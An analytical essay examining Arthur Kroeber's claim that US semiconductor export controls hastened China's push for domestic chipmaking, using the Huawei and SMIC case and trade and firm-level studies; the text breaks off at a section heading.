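# Arthur Kroeber's argument that US export controls speed up China's drive to make its own chips

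## What Kroeber argues, and the controls he is arguing about

Since 2018 the United States has used export controls to keep advanced chip technology from Chinese companies. These rules require sellers to get a government licence before sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad, and officials often refuse licences for China. The early controls targeted a few firms, including the telecom company Huawei. Later ones cover the most powerful AI chips and many of the machines that make chips. US officials defend the policy mainly on national security grounds, because chips that train language models can also have military uses. A common objection is that the policy defeats itself, because Chinese companies have little reason to buy worse Chinese chips while they can buy American ones, but will build an industry to replace the American chips once they lose access to them.

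Arthur Kroeber is among those who make this objection. He founded Gavekal Dragonomics, a consultancy that researches the Chinese economy, and wrote *China's Economy: What Everyone Needs to Know*. He first went to China in 1985 and lived there more or less full time until 2015. He studies the economy as a whole, and much of the detail on chips comes from Dan Wang, who co-wrote the fullest statement of the argument with him. Wang writes in the acknowledgments of *Breakneck* that Kroeber set him to study Chinese technology after the two had lunch in 2016.

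### The controls

Most companies that sell advanced chips do not manufacture them. Huawei, like Nvidia and Apple, designs its chips and pays a foundry to make them. The leading foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, and the leading Chinese one is SMIC. Foundries label each generation of manufacturing technology with a number of nanometres, and newer generations have smaller numbers. The label reflects density and performance, so no part of a "7nm-class" chip has to measure seven nanometres. TSMC began making 7nm-class chips in 2018 and has since advanced several generations.

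A foundry uses light to print circuits onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres and can print much finer lines in one pass. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and it has never shipped one to China. DUV machines can still make 7nm-class chips, and TSMC used them for its first chips of that class, but the foundry has to print some layers in several passes and align the passes almost perfectly. Each extra pass takes time and ruins some chips, which lowers the yield, the share of chips on a finished wafer that work. So a foundry that is able to make 7nm-class chips may still make few of them, at a high cost.

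The main steps in the controls were these:

- 2018: In April the Commerce Department barred US firms from supplying ZTE, another Chinese telecom company, and lifted the ban three months later. In October it cut off Fujian Jinhua, a young maker of memory chips.
- May 2019: The department put Huawei on the Entity List, its list of organisations to which controlled exports need a licence.
- May and August 2020: New rules reached factories outside the United States. Any foundry that used US tools or software now needed a licence to make chips for Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying it that September.
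- December 2020: The department added SMIC to the Entity List.
- October 7, 2022: The Biden administration restricted sales of high-end AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment to China as a whole. Nvidia and its rival AMD had already come under limits on their best chips, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a study from the Washington think tank.
- 2023 and 2024: President Biden signed an order in August 2023 to restrict American investment in Chinese chips, quantum computing and AI, according to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*. His administration tightened the chip rules that October and again in December 2024.
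- 2025: The Trump administration blocked the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to fit the earlier rules, in April, and let it through in July. In December Trump said that he would allow the stronger H200 as well.

The October 2022 rules matter most for judging Kroeber's argument because they changed the purpose of the controls. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* quotes Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, describing the older policy as a "sliding scale", under which China could advance as long as the United States stayed a couple of generations ahead. Sullivan now wanted the largest lead possible. The new rules also set a fixed limit on Chinese chipmaking and, according to CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls*, aimed to degrade abilities that China already had. Whether the controls succeed depends on which goal they are judged by. If the goal is to hold China to the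 fixed limit, every Chinese chip beyond it is a failure. If the goal is the largest lead, a Chinese advance matters only when it narrows the gap, and controls that slow China by some years have succeeded even while China improves.

### An ambition older than the controls

Kroeber does not think the United States gave China the idea of making its own chips. In his 2024 essay for Brookings, *Unleashing "new quality productive forces"*, he traces the belief that technology is the root of national power to the Self-Strengthening Movement of the 19th century, whose members blamed China's defeats in the Opium Wars on a gap in military technology. From 1979 Chinese leaders put general economic growth first. In Kroeber's account, the focus returned to technology in December 2005, when the government published a Medium- and Long-Term Plan for Science and Technology Development. The plan introduced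 the slogan "indigenous innovation" and came with sixteen state projects, whose targets included high-end semiconductors.

More plans followed before the US listed Huawei, including a 2010 list of "strategic emerging industries." In 2014 the government set up the National Integrated Circuit Fund, which raised public and private money and invested it in chip companies much as a venture capitalist would. Made in China 2025, published in 2015, added targets for self-sufficiency and market share. Wang (2021) points out in *China's Sputnik Moment* that an advisory document connected with that plan set exact goals: Chinese firms should master EUV lithography by 2025, and Chinese chip production should equal 49 to 75 percent of the domestic market by 2030.

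The plans had not produced a strong chip industry. Wang wrote in that essay that China had "barely crossed the starting line" in semiconductors. He could not blame American restrictions for this. In an interview with The Wire China from about January 2021, he observed that Chinese chipmakers had never caught up even while they could buy most of the leading tools.

His explanation is that the plans lacked customers. The state could tell ministries and state-owned companies to buy inferior Chinese parts, but it had much less control over private firms such as Huawei, which competed abroad and wanted the best components on the market, most of them American. A Chinese supplier of second-rate chips therefore could not sell to the buyers who would have forced it to improve. Chinese leaders already had the will to make chips at home by 2005, so the controls could add little there. But if the plans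 lacked demand from private companies, the controls could supply it.

### From "accelerant" to "Sputnik moment"

Kroeber's early comments on the technology dispute concern American motives. According to the Nikkei Asian Review, he said on a conference call on April 17, 2018, the day after the ban on ZTE, that there was probably a desire in the United States to "retard the progress" of ZTE and Huawei in 5G. That leaves open whether the controls would work.

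Others made the backfire argument before Kroeber. Soon after the Huawei listing, *Why Blacklisting Huawei Could Backfire*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warned that the US government might be helping China become more independent. It noted that Chinese technology companies had until then taken up the party's talk of self-reliance only reluctantly. At Gavekal it was Wang who developed the case. In the Wire China interview, he compared Huawei to NASA in the 1960s. NASA needed chips that worked and cared little what they cost, and its orders helped create the American semiconductor industry. Huawei was now rich, technically able and desperate for parts, and it could do the same for Chinese suppliers it would once have ignored.

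In his July 2021 *Foreign Affairs* essay, Wang thought that China's Sputnik moment came when Chinese companies realised they could not count on the United States to supply their technology. The launch of Sputnik, a Soviet satellite, in 1957 had frightened Americans into spending heavily on science and education. Some commentators had placed China's equivalent shock earlier, in 2016, when the London-built program AlphaGo beat the best Go players.

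Kroeber made the argument in a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Why China's manufacturing economy is dominating*. He said Xi Jinping had been shifting the government's attention from growth to technology since coming to power in 2012, and more visibly from about 2015. In Kroeber's account, Trump's trade war and Biden's controls then convinced Chinese leaders that the United States wanted to hold back their technology and had some power to do it, so they had to replicate the core technologies at home, whatever it took. "That was an accelerant of this tendency," he said.

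That August, Wang and Kroeber (2025) used stronger wording in *The Real China Model*, another *Foreign Affairs* article, which they wrote together. They argued that US technology restrictions had not blocked China's progress but had "triggered a Sputnik moment in China". Daniel Castro made a version of this argument in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, published by Tech Policy Press in June 2026, and identified Huawei as the main beneficiary.

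### The argument in steps, and the three claims inside it

Put together from these texts, the argument runs as follows:

1. Chinese leaders already wanted technological autonomy.
2. The controls showed them, and showed private companies, that the United States could cut off supply.
3. The state and the companies therefore spent more on domestic substitutes.
4. China has the workforce, the manufacturing experience and the money to turn that spending into working technology.
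5. So the controls hasten the independence that US officials wanted to prevent.

Kroeber's history of the plans shows that China's ambition to make its own chips is old, and ZTE's production halt in 2018 made clear that supply was at risk. Establishing whether the controls caused spending to rise requires data. His argument depends most on the premise about China's ability to make its own chips, which is also where his general account of the Chinese economy fits the chip industry least well.

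Wang and Kroeber base that premise on "process knowledge", which engineers and workers gain by making a product and then improving it. China has more than 70 million industrial workers, and a worker in Shenzhen may assemble iPhones one year and later build drones or car batteries. Process knowledge explains well how Xiaomi, a phone company, came to sell a fast electric car within a few years of deciding to try. But phone assembly teaches little about running a chip line, and Wang himself had said in the Wire China interview that Chinese chip manufacturers had not really been able to accumulate process knowledge. They may be accumulating it now, but the success of Chinese cars and drones does not establish that they are.

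Kroeber's own theory of why Chinese industrial policy works raises a second difficulty for his argument. He told Patel that it works because Chinese companies export and because they face foreign rivals at home. In a closed market, a company can win by cultivating officials, which in his view is why countries fail when they try to replace imports while keeping foreign competitors out. His best example is the electric car. By 2018 Chinese makers were good at batteries but bad at designing cars that people wanted. The government let Tesla build its own factory in Shanghai, and by about 2022 BYD and others could match Tesla on price and quality. Controls on advanced chips instead remove the strongest foreign competitor and leave Chinese suppliers with customers who have nowhere else to go. One possible reply, based on Wang's comparison with NASA, is that a customer as demanding as Huawei might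 push suppliers to improve as a foreign rival would. That could be right, but it relies heavily on one company.

The argument contains three claims, and the texts do not support them equally. The effort claim is that controls raised Chinese demand for domestic chip technology and spending on it. The capability claim is that China can make better chips, or more of them, sooner than it could have without the controls. The policy claim is that the controls therefore failed, or did the United States more harm than good.

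The Patel interview supports little beyond the claim that the controls increased China's effort to make its own chips. Kroeber said they accelerated a tendency of Chinese policy. When the conversation turned to China's shortage of computing power for AI, he left open how fast China could "solve the chip problem domestically". Patel suggested that export controls might still have been "net good", and Kroeber neither took up the suggestion nor disputed it.

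Strictly, a Sputnik moment is a fright followed by a burst of effort. Wang and Kroeber plainly mean more, because they go on to describe Chinese companies as bigger, "meaner" and much less dependent on American ones than a decade earlier. But that compares China in 2025 with China in 2015. Chinese makers of solar panels and electric cars also grew enormously in those years, and chip controls had little to do with it. To show that the controls made China more capable, Wang and Kroeber would have to compare China today with how it would have developed if it could have kept buying the restricted technology.

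Only Wang's essay of 2021 makes that comparison outright. He thought it likely that "in a decade", or by 2031, China would have advanced further under the controls than it would have without them. If the United States had only screened Chinese investments and prosecuted theft of trade secrets, he expected that Made in China 2025 would have turned out like earlier plans, led by ministries and state-owned companies and achieving little for the money spent. The joint essay that Kroeber co-wrote four years later includes the Sputnik line but no such forecast.

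Wang and Kroeber make the policy claim in their joint essay, which calls the American playbook of export controls, tariffs and scattershot industrial policy "ineffective". That is a milder charge than the line about Sputnik, and the two conflict. If the controls had no effect, Chinese chipmaking would be about as advanced today without them, but if they set off a Sputnik moment, it would be less advanced. Wang and Kroeber use both ideas, so a reader has to test each one separately.

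### What Kroeber concedes, and what he would do instead

The joint essay is less triumphant than its most quoted line suggests. Wang and Kroeber call the success of the controls "mixed at best", so they accept that the controls had some success. ZTE and Fujian Jinhua nearly collapsed when they lost American technology. Huawei was "clearly battered", although its revenue had returned to its 2019 level by 2024. SMIC has learned to make 7nm-class chips but remains far less profitable than TSMC.

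They also say that the more capable Chinese companies recovered with help from lawyers and lobbyists in Washington, and they mention Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell AI chips to China again. They call those chips leading-edge, which overstates the H20's capability. The concession about lawyers and lobbyists, though made in passing, weakens the argument. A company that recovers because its lawyers found a way to keep buying American parts has not replaced those parts. Its recovery is evidence that the controls leaked, which is a different problem from controls that push China to make its own chips.

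The Chinese semiconductor industry has received more than $100 billion in direct state support since 2014, but not all of it has gone into chips. Some of the projects it funded were frauds, and businesspeople and officials stole from legitimate ones. Since 2022, courts have jailed more than a dozen senior figures in the industry for corruption, including the chief of the national chip fund. In the Brookings essay, Kroeber added that the funds had arguably missed the state's technology goals, even as the government launched a new one worth $40 billion. So his claim about China's effort can be true even if much of that effort is wasted.

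Kroeber does not expect China to become fully independent. He wrote for Brookings that even an economy as large as China's has "no hope" of completely localizing the supply chains behind high-tech goods. So even if his argument is right, Chinese firms may replace a great many foreign suppliers and still need some foreign machine or material that the United States and its allies can withhold.

Kroeber told Patel that China is giving up faster progress towards Western living standards to pursue its technology goals, and he and Wang write that the current model virtually guarantees slower growth. Patel asked why a $100 billion chip fund should slow so large an economy at all. Kroeber agreed that it need not. He thinks the damage comes from other policies that accompanied the technology drive. Chinese leaders have tightened control over internet companies, finance and health care, where most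 new jobs would arise, and have neglected consumer demand. On this view, slow growth results from a wider political choice that the chip controls only partly explain. He also thinks the obsession with self-sufficiency may hurt China in AI, because American companies can try out uses for the technology across most of the world while Chinese companies work inside a "walled garden".

Kroeber's advice follows from his belief that China is too large and capable for outside pressure to stop. In 2021 Wang had asked the US government to roll back its most punitive restrictions on Chinese technology companies, but the joint essay does not call for an end to the chip controls. Wang and Kroeber ask American leaders to stop expecting more refined controls to halt China, and to focus on strengthening American industry. Their first priority is a bigger electricity system, with nuclear power, natural gas,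 renewables, batteries and long-distance transmission lines. They also want an end to Trump's tariffs, quicker construction permits and more public money for research. They want immigration rules that let companies hire abroad, because much of the process knowledge that American industry has lost is now in other countries. Kroeber went further with Patel, saying he would let Chinese manufacturers build factories in the United States, under careful rules about data, so that Americans could learn from them as Chinese firms once learned from foreign investors.

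## The case of Huawei and SMIC

Huawei is Kroeber's main example of a company that recovered from the controls, but his consultancy, Gavekal, first expected it to fail. In August 2020 Fortune quoted Dan Wang, then a Gavekal analyst, as saying that the US government had "passed a death sentence on Huawei". Wang thought Huawei was "probably finished" as a maker of 5G network equipment and smartphones once its stock of chips ran out early the next year.

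The forecast was reasonable. In late 2018 only Apple and Huawei sold phones with 7nm-class processors, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a 2023 study by Gregory Allen. Huawei sold 240 million phones in 2019, but it relied on TSMC to make their processors. The Entity List alone had done Huawei limited harm, because American companies could still sell it many chips made outside the United States, and it replaced others with its own designs, made by foreign foundries. In May 2020 Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary, complained of Huawei's "indigenization effort" and added that it still depended on American technology. So within a year of the listing a US official was describing something like the effort claim, though Huawei had taken over only the design of its chips, not their manufacture.

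The rules of May and August 2020 cut off the manufacture of Huawei's chips. Huawei stockpiled chips while it still could, then sold its Honor phone business and a server business to make the stockpile last longer. Its revenue fell 28.5 percent between 2020 and 2021. According to CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip*, Huawei had reportedly used up its 7nm-class chips by the third quarter of 2022. Early in 2023 it told investors that it hoped to sell 30 million phones that year, 88 percent fewer than in 2019. Wang was close to right about smartphones for about three years, though he was wrong about network equipment.

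On August 29, 2023, while US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with 5G speeds and a new processor, the Kirin 9000S. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, found features on the chip that identified SMIC as its maker. Its engineers measured the spacing of the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring. The spacing was tighter than in SMIC's 14nm process and wider than in a 5nm one, which placed the chip in the 7nm class. SMIC calls the process N+2.

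SMIC had already sold 7nm-class chips by July 2022, but those were for mining cryptocurrency. Mining chips are easier to make because they do not need the dense blocks of memory that a phone processor contains. In a follow-up, *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro*, TechInsights called N+2 the most advanced process without EUV that it had found a Chinese foundry using commercially to make a complete processor of this kind.

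### How SMIC did it without EUV

A short formula gives the finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a row of evenly spaced lines. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and a wider cone can print finer detail. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the quality of the mask and the light-sensitive coating. Engineers can lower k1 with effort, but not below 0.25 for a single exposure.

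The best DUV machines reach an aperture of 1.35 by filling the gap between lens and wafer with water. If k1 is 0.28, their limit is 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or about 40 nanometres. The usual EUV machine has an aperture of only 0.33, but its much shorter wavelength lowers the limit to 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.33, or about 12 nanometres, if k1 is 0.3.

Suppose a layer of a chip needs a half-pitch of 20 nanometres, so a new line begins every 40. An EUV machine can print the whole layer in one exposure. A DUV machine can begin a line only every 80 nanometres, so the foundry prints every second line, etches those lines into the wafer, coats it again and prints the missing lines from a second mask. If the second set is a few nanometres off, some gaps become too narrow and others too wide. Another method is to coat the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then remove the line, which leaves two walls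 in its place. Foundries can repeat these steps to get even finer patterns.

CSIS estimated that SMIC might have to use a DUV machine three or four times on a single chip. Every extra exposure requires more etching, cleaning and measuring, and each added step can spoil some chips. If 20 extra steps each spoiled one chip in a hundred, SMIC would lose about 18 percent of its output.

Working without EUV adds to SMIC's costs, but not cripplingly. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) estimated in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that this would raise lithography costs for a future 5nm process by 55 to 60 percent. (This is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not Kroeber's interviewer.) Lithography makes up only about 30 percent of the cost of processing a wafer, so the total would rise by about a fifth, before counting the chips lost to lower yield. A company that had to compete with TSMC on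 price would struggle with that increase, but SMIC had state support and a customer that TSMC could no longer serve.

### Kroeber's reading

In their August 2025 essay, Wang and Kroeber write that Huawei's revenue has returned to its 2019 level, that the company invested billions in replacing American chips, and that it is now one of China's leading semiconductor innovators. They also say that SMIC has doubled its revenue since the US sanctioned it in 2020 and has produced 7nm-class chips, which observers had thought unlikely.

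The revenue figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Huawei's sales grew by 19 percent in 2019, according to Fortune. If they had grown by even 5 percent a year after that, its 2024 revenue would have been about 28 percent above the 2019 level. Instead, revenue only returned to that level after five years, which means that Huawei survived but lost years of growth. SMIC's revenue did grow, but it includes sales of older kinds of chip to many customers, and a foundry can double those sales without getting any closer to TSMC's best technology.

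The 7nm-class chip is better evidence, because SMIC needed real skill to make it. But the chip surprised people partly because their forecasts were poor. Engineers knew from TSMC's first 7nm-class chips that the method worked, and SMIC still had access to most of the equipment.

### Leaky controls

Douglas Fuller, who studies Chinese technology policy at Copenhagen Business School, thinks this access enabled SMIC to make the chip. In *Tech War or Phony War?* (2023), he calls that ability "a direct result of loose licensing".

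The rules for SMIC were weak from the start. From December 2020 the Commerce Department presumed that it would refuse licences for equipment "uniquely required" to make chips of 10nm and below. Hardly any equipment fits that description, since a foundry can sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of its 14nm equipment for the next generation, industry sources told CSIS. Between November 2020 and April 2021 the department approved 188 licences for sales to SMIC, worth nearly $42 billion, according to a Reuters analysis that CSIS cites. Officials became stricter with SMIC's most advanced plants after August 2021, but SMIC had already bought a great deal by then.

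The wider controls of October 2022 also had gaps. The rule covered DUV machines able to print 45 nanometres or finer, but exporters had to calculate the resolution using a formula with k1 set at 0.35. That gives 50 nanometres for the best DUV machines, so the rule did not cover them, although Fuller notes that they can print 38. He also reports that SMIC ordered equipment in the name of its older plants when only its advanced Shanghai plant could plausibly use it. Outside vendors, some of them probably SMIC subsidiaries, bought the spare parts.

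Fuller's claim that officials approved licences freely after October 2022 rests on one unnamed source close to American equipment makers. But Patel and his co-authors also wrote that the United States kept granting licences, and the engineering evidence also suggests that SMIC relied on foreign equipment. Industry experts told CSIS that all of China's equipment makers together could not supply even 10 percent of the types of advanced machine that a 7nm-class plant needs. Industry officials thought that Huawei had most likely designed the Kirin 9000S with pirated American software. Huawei had replaced TSMC with SMIC, which is domestic substitution, but SMIC had not replaced its own foreign suppliers. The chip was therefore weak evidence of indigenization in 2023.

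Fuller accepts part of Kroeber's mechanism. He writes that if Chinese chipmakers came to expect loose licensing, they might lose interest in buying Chinese equipment, which implies that strict licensing would keep them interested. He also expected strict licensing to hurt China by eventually forcing SMIC back from 7nm to 14nm as its machines wore out. SMIC has moved forward instead. Either officials were never that strict, or other suppliers provided what SMIC needed, and it is impossible to tell which from the chips alone.

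Gregory Allen made a related objection in an interview with The Wire China after the October 2023 rules. He thinks a country can sensibly sell China almost everything and use the profits to stay ahead, or sell it almost nothing. He sees no sense in repeatedly announcing that China must not advance while still selling it the equipment it needs to advance. He calls that "the worst of all possible worlds" because it gives China the motive to replace American suppliers without taking away the means. His example is the memory-chip maker YMTC, which had 800 employees working full time on removing American suppliers in 2019, more than three years before the United States put it on the Entity List.

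Allen fully accepts the effort claim but draws the opposite conclusion from Kroeber. He wants tighter controls that Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea share, since stricter American licensing alone would send Chinese buyers to non-American suppliers. He distinguishes the threat of a cut-off, which makes Chinese companies try harder, from the cut-off itself, which makes it harder for them to succeed. The Sputnik comparison doesn't separate these effects. Kroeber could reply that real controls will always block less than they threaten to, because companies lobby for exceptions and allies have their own interests. If he is right, perfect controls are impossible, and Washington should judge imperfect ones by their results.

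### Could SMIC make enough of them?

Many analysts in 2023 doubted that SMIC could make these chips in quantity. Raimondo said she had seen "no evidence" that it could. CSIS said SMIC's yield might be as low as 15 percent, while Allen's industry sources put it at roughly 50. Patel and colleagues called the low figures nonsense. They had heard of a defect rate of about 0.14 (in the industry's usual unit, defects per square centimetre). If defects fall at random, about 86 percent of chips the size of the Kirin 9000S would have none at that rate, though some of those would still run too slowly or use too much power.

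The difference in yield greatly affected how many phones Huawei could make. One of Allen's sources said SMIC could process 35,000 advanced wafers a month and used about a third of that capacity for 7nm-class chips. At his figure of 550 Huawei chips per wafer, that is enough for about 38 million phones a year with a 50 percent yield, but fewer than 12 million with a 15 percent yield. Analysts with ties to Huawei's suppliers said the company expected to sell 60 million phones in 2024, most or all with SMIC's chips.

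The technology analyst Kirk Yang told Fortune (2023) that Huawei and its partners were "probably losing money on every chip". Even if so, the state could afford the losses. Allen calculated that if SMIC tripled its output of 7nm-class wafers to 35,000 a month, buying all of them at about the price Apple had paid TSMC would cost $4.2 billion a year.

Huawei's later phones answered some of these doubts. The Pura 70 of 2024 had a new processor, the Kirin 9010, which TechInsights traced to the same 7nm process, as Sohail reported in *Huawei's Pura 70 Ultra Teardown Reveals The Kirin 9010 Is Mass Produced*. SMIC could therefore supply chips for a second line of expensive phones, but its process had not visibly improved. The Mate 80 of November 2025 did show an improvement. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found that SMIC had made the phone's Kirin 9030 chip with a denser process, N+3.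 CSIS therefore overstated the limit in 2023 when it wrote that the lack of EUV put a "hard stop" on going below 7nm.

Patel and his co-authors erred in the other direction by expecting a "true 5nm" chip from SMIC in 2025 or 2026. TechInsights found SMIC's N+3 process significantly less dense than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. SemiAnalysis later dismantled a Kirin 9030. Its closest wires were 32.5 nanometres apart, compared with 36 nanometres in Intel's newest laptop chips, according to Tom's Hardware. But SMIC's process fit 38 percent fewer transistors than Intel's could in the same area, because density also depends on the size and layout of the transistors.

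Comparing Huawei's current chips with its earlier ones is more telling. TSMC was already making 5nm chips for Huawei before the cut-off in September 2020. Five years later, the best phone processor Huawei could get from SMIC still packed transistors less densely than the one TSMC had made.

Huawei's phone sales have held up better than the doubters expected. Phone shipments in China fell 7 percent in the first eight months of 2026 while Huawei's rose 13 percent, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026). The average price of a Huawei phone fell by almost 15 percent in the second quarter, which suggests that cheaper models accounted for part of the growth. But Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, said in September 2026 that China's advanced chipmaking capacity "remains very limited"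 and that Huawei's phones and AI chips compete for it.

### Huawei thanks the United States

Huawei's leaders now make Kroeber's argument. Around the start of June 2026, an interviewer asked Xu Zhijun, the company's rotating chairman, how Huawei had come up with a new chip design, LogicFolding. Xu said Huawei would not have done it if the United States had not forced it to. He thanked the Americans for "enabling our country's semiconductor industry chain to truly grow", according to a translation from the site Huawei Central quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei chairman thanks the US for export restrictions on chips*.

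Xu knows why Huawei made its decisions, so his remark is useful evidence for the effort claim. But he is also an interested party, because Huawei sells its phones partly on national pride and gains if Washington concludes that the controls are pointless. Statements that don't flatter Huawei deserve more trust, such as Yu's remarks about capacity and Xu's own statement in September that Huawei could not make enough AI chips to meet Chinese demand.

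LogicFolding is an example of the innovation that the controls encouraged. A normal processor has its logic circuits in one flat layer. Huawei stacks them in layers and connects them vertically. *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip*, an article by Li and Ma (2026) in the state-run Global Times, likens this to turning a one-storey flat into a duplex. Signals travel shorter distances, so the chip can run faster without smaller transistors. Huawei says that its top Mate 90 phones, which use the design, perform 31 percent better overall than the previous generation.

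The drawback is that stacked chips need more wafers, and China is short of advanced wafers. Xu is probably right that Huawei would not have built LogicFolding without the controls, since a company that can buy TSMC's newest chips has less need of it. But LogicFolding, though clever, does not put Huawei ahead of where it would have been without the controls.

Huawei also says that the new processor contains no American-made components (Amir, 2026, *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made components*). Even if true, the claim covers only the chip's components, not the machines used to make it. Huawei has not named the manufacturer, though observers widely believe it is SMIC. Yu said that China's advanced chipmaking still relies on DUV machines.

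### Sooner than without the controls?

Several facts about SMIC count against the idea that the controls brought its 7nm-class chip forward. According to CSIS, the company announced its two advanced Shanghai plants in 2017, before the ban on ZTE. It was working on its N+2 process by early 2020, before Huawei lost TSMC and SMIC had its own stock market listing. At about that time, ASML was ready to ship EUV machines to China, and SMIC planned to develop a process for them with European research laboratories. Without the controls, SMIC might have had EUV machines for years by now.

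However, Huawei would have had little reason to give SMIC its best designs while TSMC was still willing to make them. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to place large early orders that would help SMIC improve new processes, as Apple does for TSMC. This is a more practical version of Wang's comparison with NASA, and SMIC's progress from mining chips to phone processors fits it.

The controls gave SMIC a demanding customer but denied it the best machine, and nobody can observe how SMIC would have done with both or with neither. The case shows that Huawei could recover from losing TSMC and that SMIC could make good phone processors without EUV, but it cannot show that the controls made either happen sooner.

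## Studies of firms, trade and spending

Huawei is unusual, so its history cannot show how Chinese companies in general reacted to the controls. Data on many firms and products are more useful, because the controls covered some and not others. Comparing the data from before and after the controls is still not enough, because domestic suppliers would probably have gained some ground anyway. Chinese leaders wanted self-reliance well before 2019, and chip companies everywhere spend heavily in booms and cut back in slumps. The effort claim concerns only the extra ground that domestic suppliers gained because of the controls.

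### Subtracting the trend

Economists often estimate that extra part with a method called difference-in-differences. They follow one group that the policy affected and another that it did not, then subtract the second group's change from the first's. Here is an example with invented numbers for the share of chipmaking tools that Chinese factories buy from Chinese suppliers:

| Invented example | Before | After | Change |
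|---|---|---|---|
| Tools under US controls | 10% | 25% | +15 points |
| Tools not under controls | 20% | 28% | +8 points |
| Estimated effect of the controls | | | 7 points |

The 8 points represent the effect of everything that would have happened anyway, such as subsidies and better Chinese products. The two groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that both shares would have risen by the same number of points without the controls. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the two groups' shares moved together before the policy began.

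The estimate is also wrong if the controls affect the second group. A factory manager who sees American etching tools come under control might buy Chinese cleaning tools as well as Chinese etching tools, in case cleaning tools are controlled next. The controls would have caused the cleaning-tool purchase, but the calculation treats it as part of the trend. If 3 of the 8 points arose this way, the true trend was 5 points and the controls added 10. The estimate of 7 points is too high if Chinese toolmakers moved their best engineers from uncontrolled tools to controlled ones, because the uncontrolled share then rose less than it otherwise would have.

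Subsidies cause a similar problem. A government that wants self-reliance will probably subsidise the same tools that Washington restricts, so the estimated effect of the controls will include gains that the subsidies produced. Those gains support the effort claim if the controls prompted the subsidies, but not if the government had already planned them.

### What listed companies did

Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership*, made this kind of comparison for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They matched the names of Chinese organisations on the Entity List and two related US lists to a commercial database of companies' suppliers and customers. This gave them 92 listed Chinese organisations and 358 of their suppliers, with data up to the third quarter of 2023. They compared listed Chinese companies with unlisted ones over the three years before and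 after each listing.

After being listed, Chinese companies ended more relationships with US suppliers than unlisted companies did, and formed more new ones with Chinese suppliers. Their total number of suppliers did not change significantly, but the Chinese share rose. Before the listings, supplier relationships had followed similar trends in both groups. The effort claim predicts this shift, though not all the replacement suppliers were Chinese. Revenue also rose at non-US companies that already supplied the listed firms, especially those based in countries allied with the United States.

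The study counts relationships, so it gives a packaging supplier the same weight as a processor supplier. The database relies on company filings, press releases and news reports, and a Chinese company that the US has just listed has good reason to advertise its Chinese suppliers and keep quiet about its American ones. Many of the listed companies were in telecoms, transport and electronic equipment, so the result is not specific to chips.

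The controls also affected the comparison group. American suppliers that had a customer listed became wary of China in general, ending relationships with unlisted Chinese customers 50 to 75 percent more often and forming 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones. If those unlisted companies also turned to Chinese suppliers, Crosignani and colleagues have underestimated the effect, so this flaw probably makes the evidence for the effort claim look weaker than it is.

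The study also found that affected US suppliers lost an average of $857 million in market value after a customer was put on an export control list, or about $130 billion in total. Their revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent, but their capital investment did not fall significantly.

### China bought more foreign machines

In *Throwing sand in the chips*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) used monthly exports from the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia between January 2017 and August 2024. Their 32 product categories range from vacuum pumps to memory chips. They compared exports of controlled products to China with exports of the same products to other countries, and with exports of uncontrolled chip-related products to China. They studied four rounds of rules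 that applied to all of China, from June 2020 to November 2023, and left out controls on single companies such as Huawei.

US chip exports to China fell by 22 to 36 percent, depending on the method. The smaller figure comes from the method the authors prefer and is only weakly significant. Other countries did not clearly fill the gap, since their chip exports to China did not change significantly on average and Taiwan's fell by about 26 percent. But other countries' exports of chipmaking tools to China rose by 23 to 66 percent, with increases of 139 percent for the European Union and 65 percent for Japan. US tool exports did not fall significantly, so China was buying more machines overall, not just replacing American ones with Dutch and Japanese ones.

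This only partly supports the effort claim. A company that builds chip factories is making an effort, and those factories can replace imported chips, but buying a Dutch machine does not help Chinese toolmakers. The timing also suggests stockpiling. The increase became large only about eight months after new rules took effect. It was 28 percent for the October 2022 round and 74 percent for the November 2023 round, when the Netherlands and Japan were introducing their own controls. A company that buys machines early because it expects a ban is reacting to the controls, but it is not yet replacing foreign technology.

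Bonnet and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese industrial policy might have raised demand for the products that Washington controlled. Their method cannot fully rule this out, because a surge in Chinese demand for one kind of machine would look like an effect of the controls. When they allowed for changes in Chinese demand across broader groups of products, the larger estimate for tools fell from 66 percent to about 37 percent. That is still a big increase, but the drop suggests that part of the original figure came from demand that had little to do with the controls.

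### Chinese tools, state money and orders to buy

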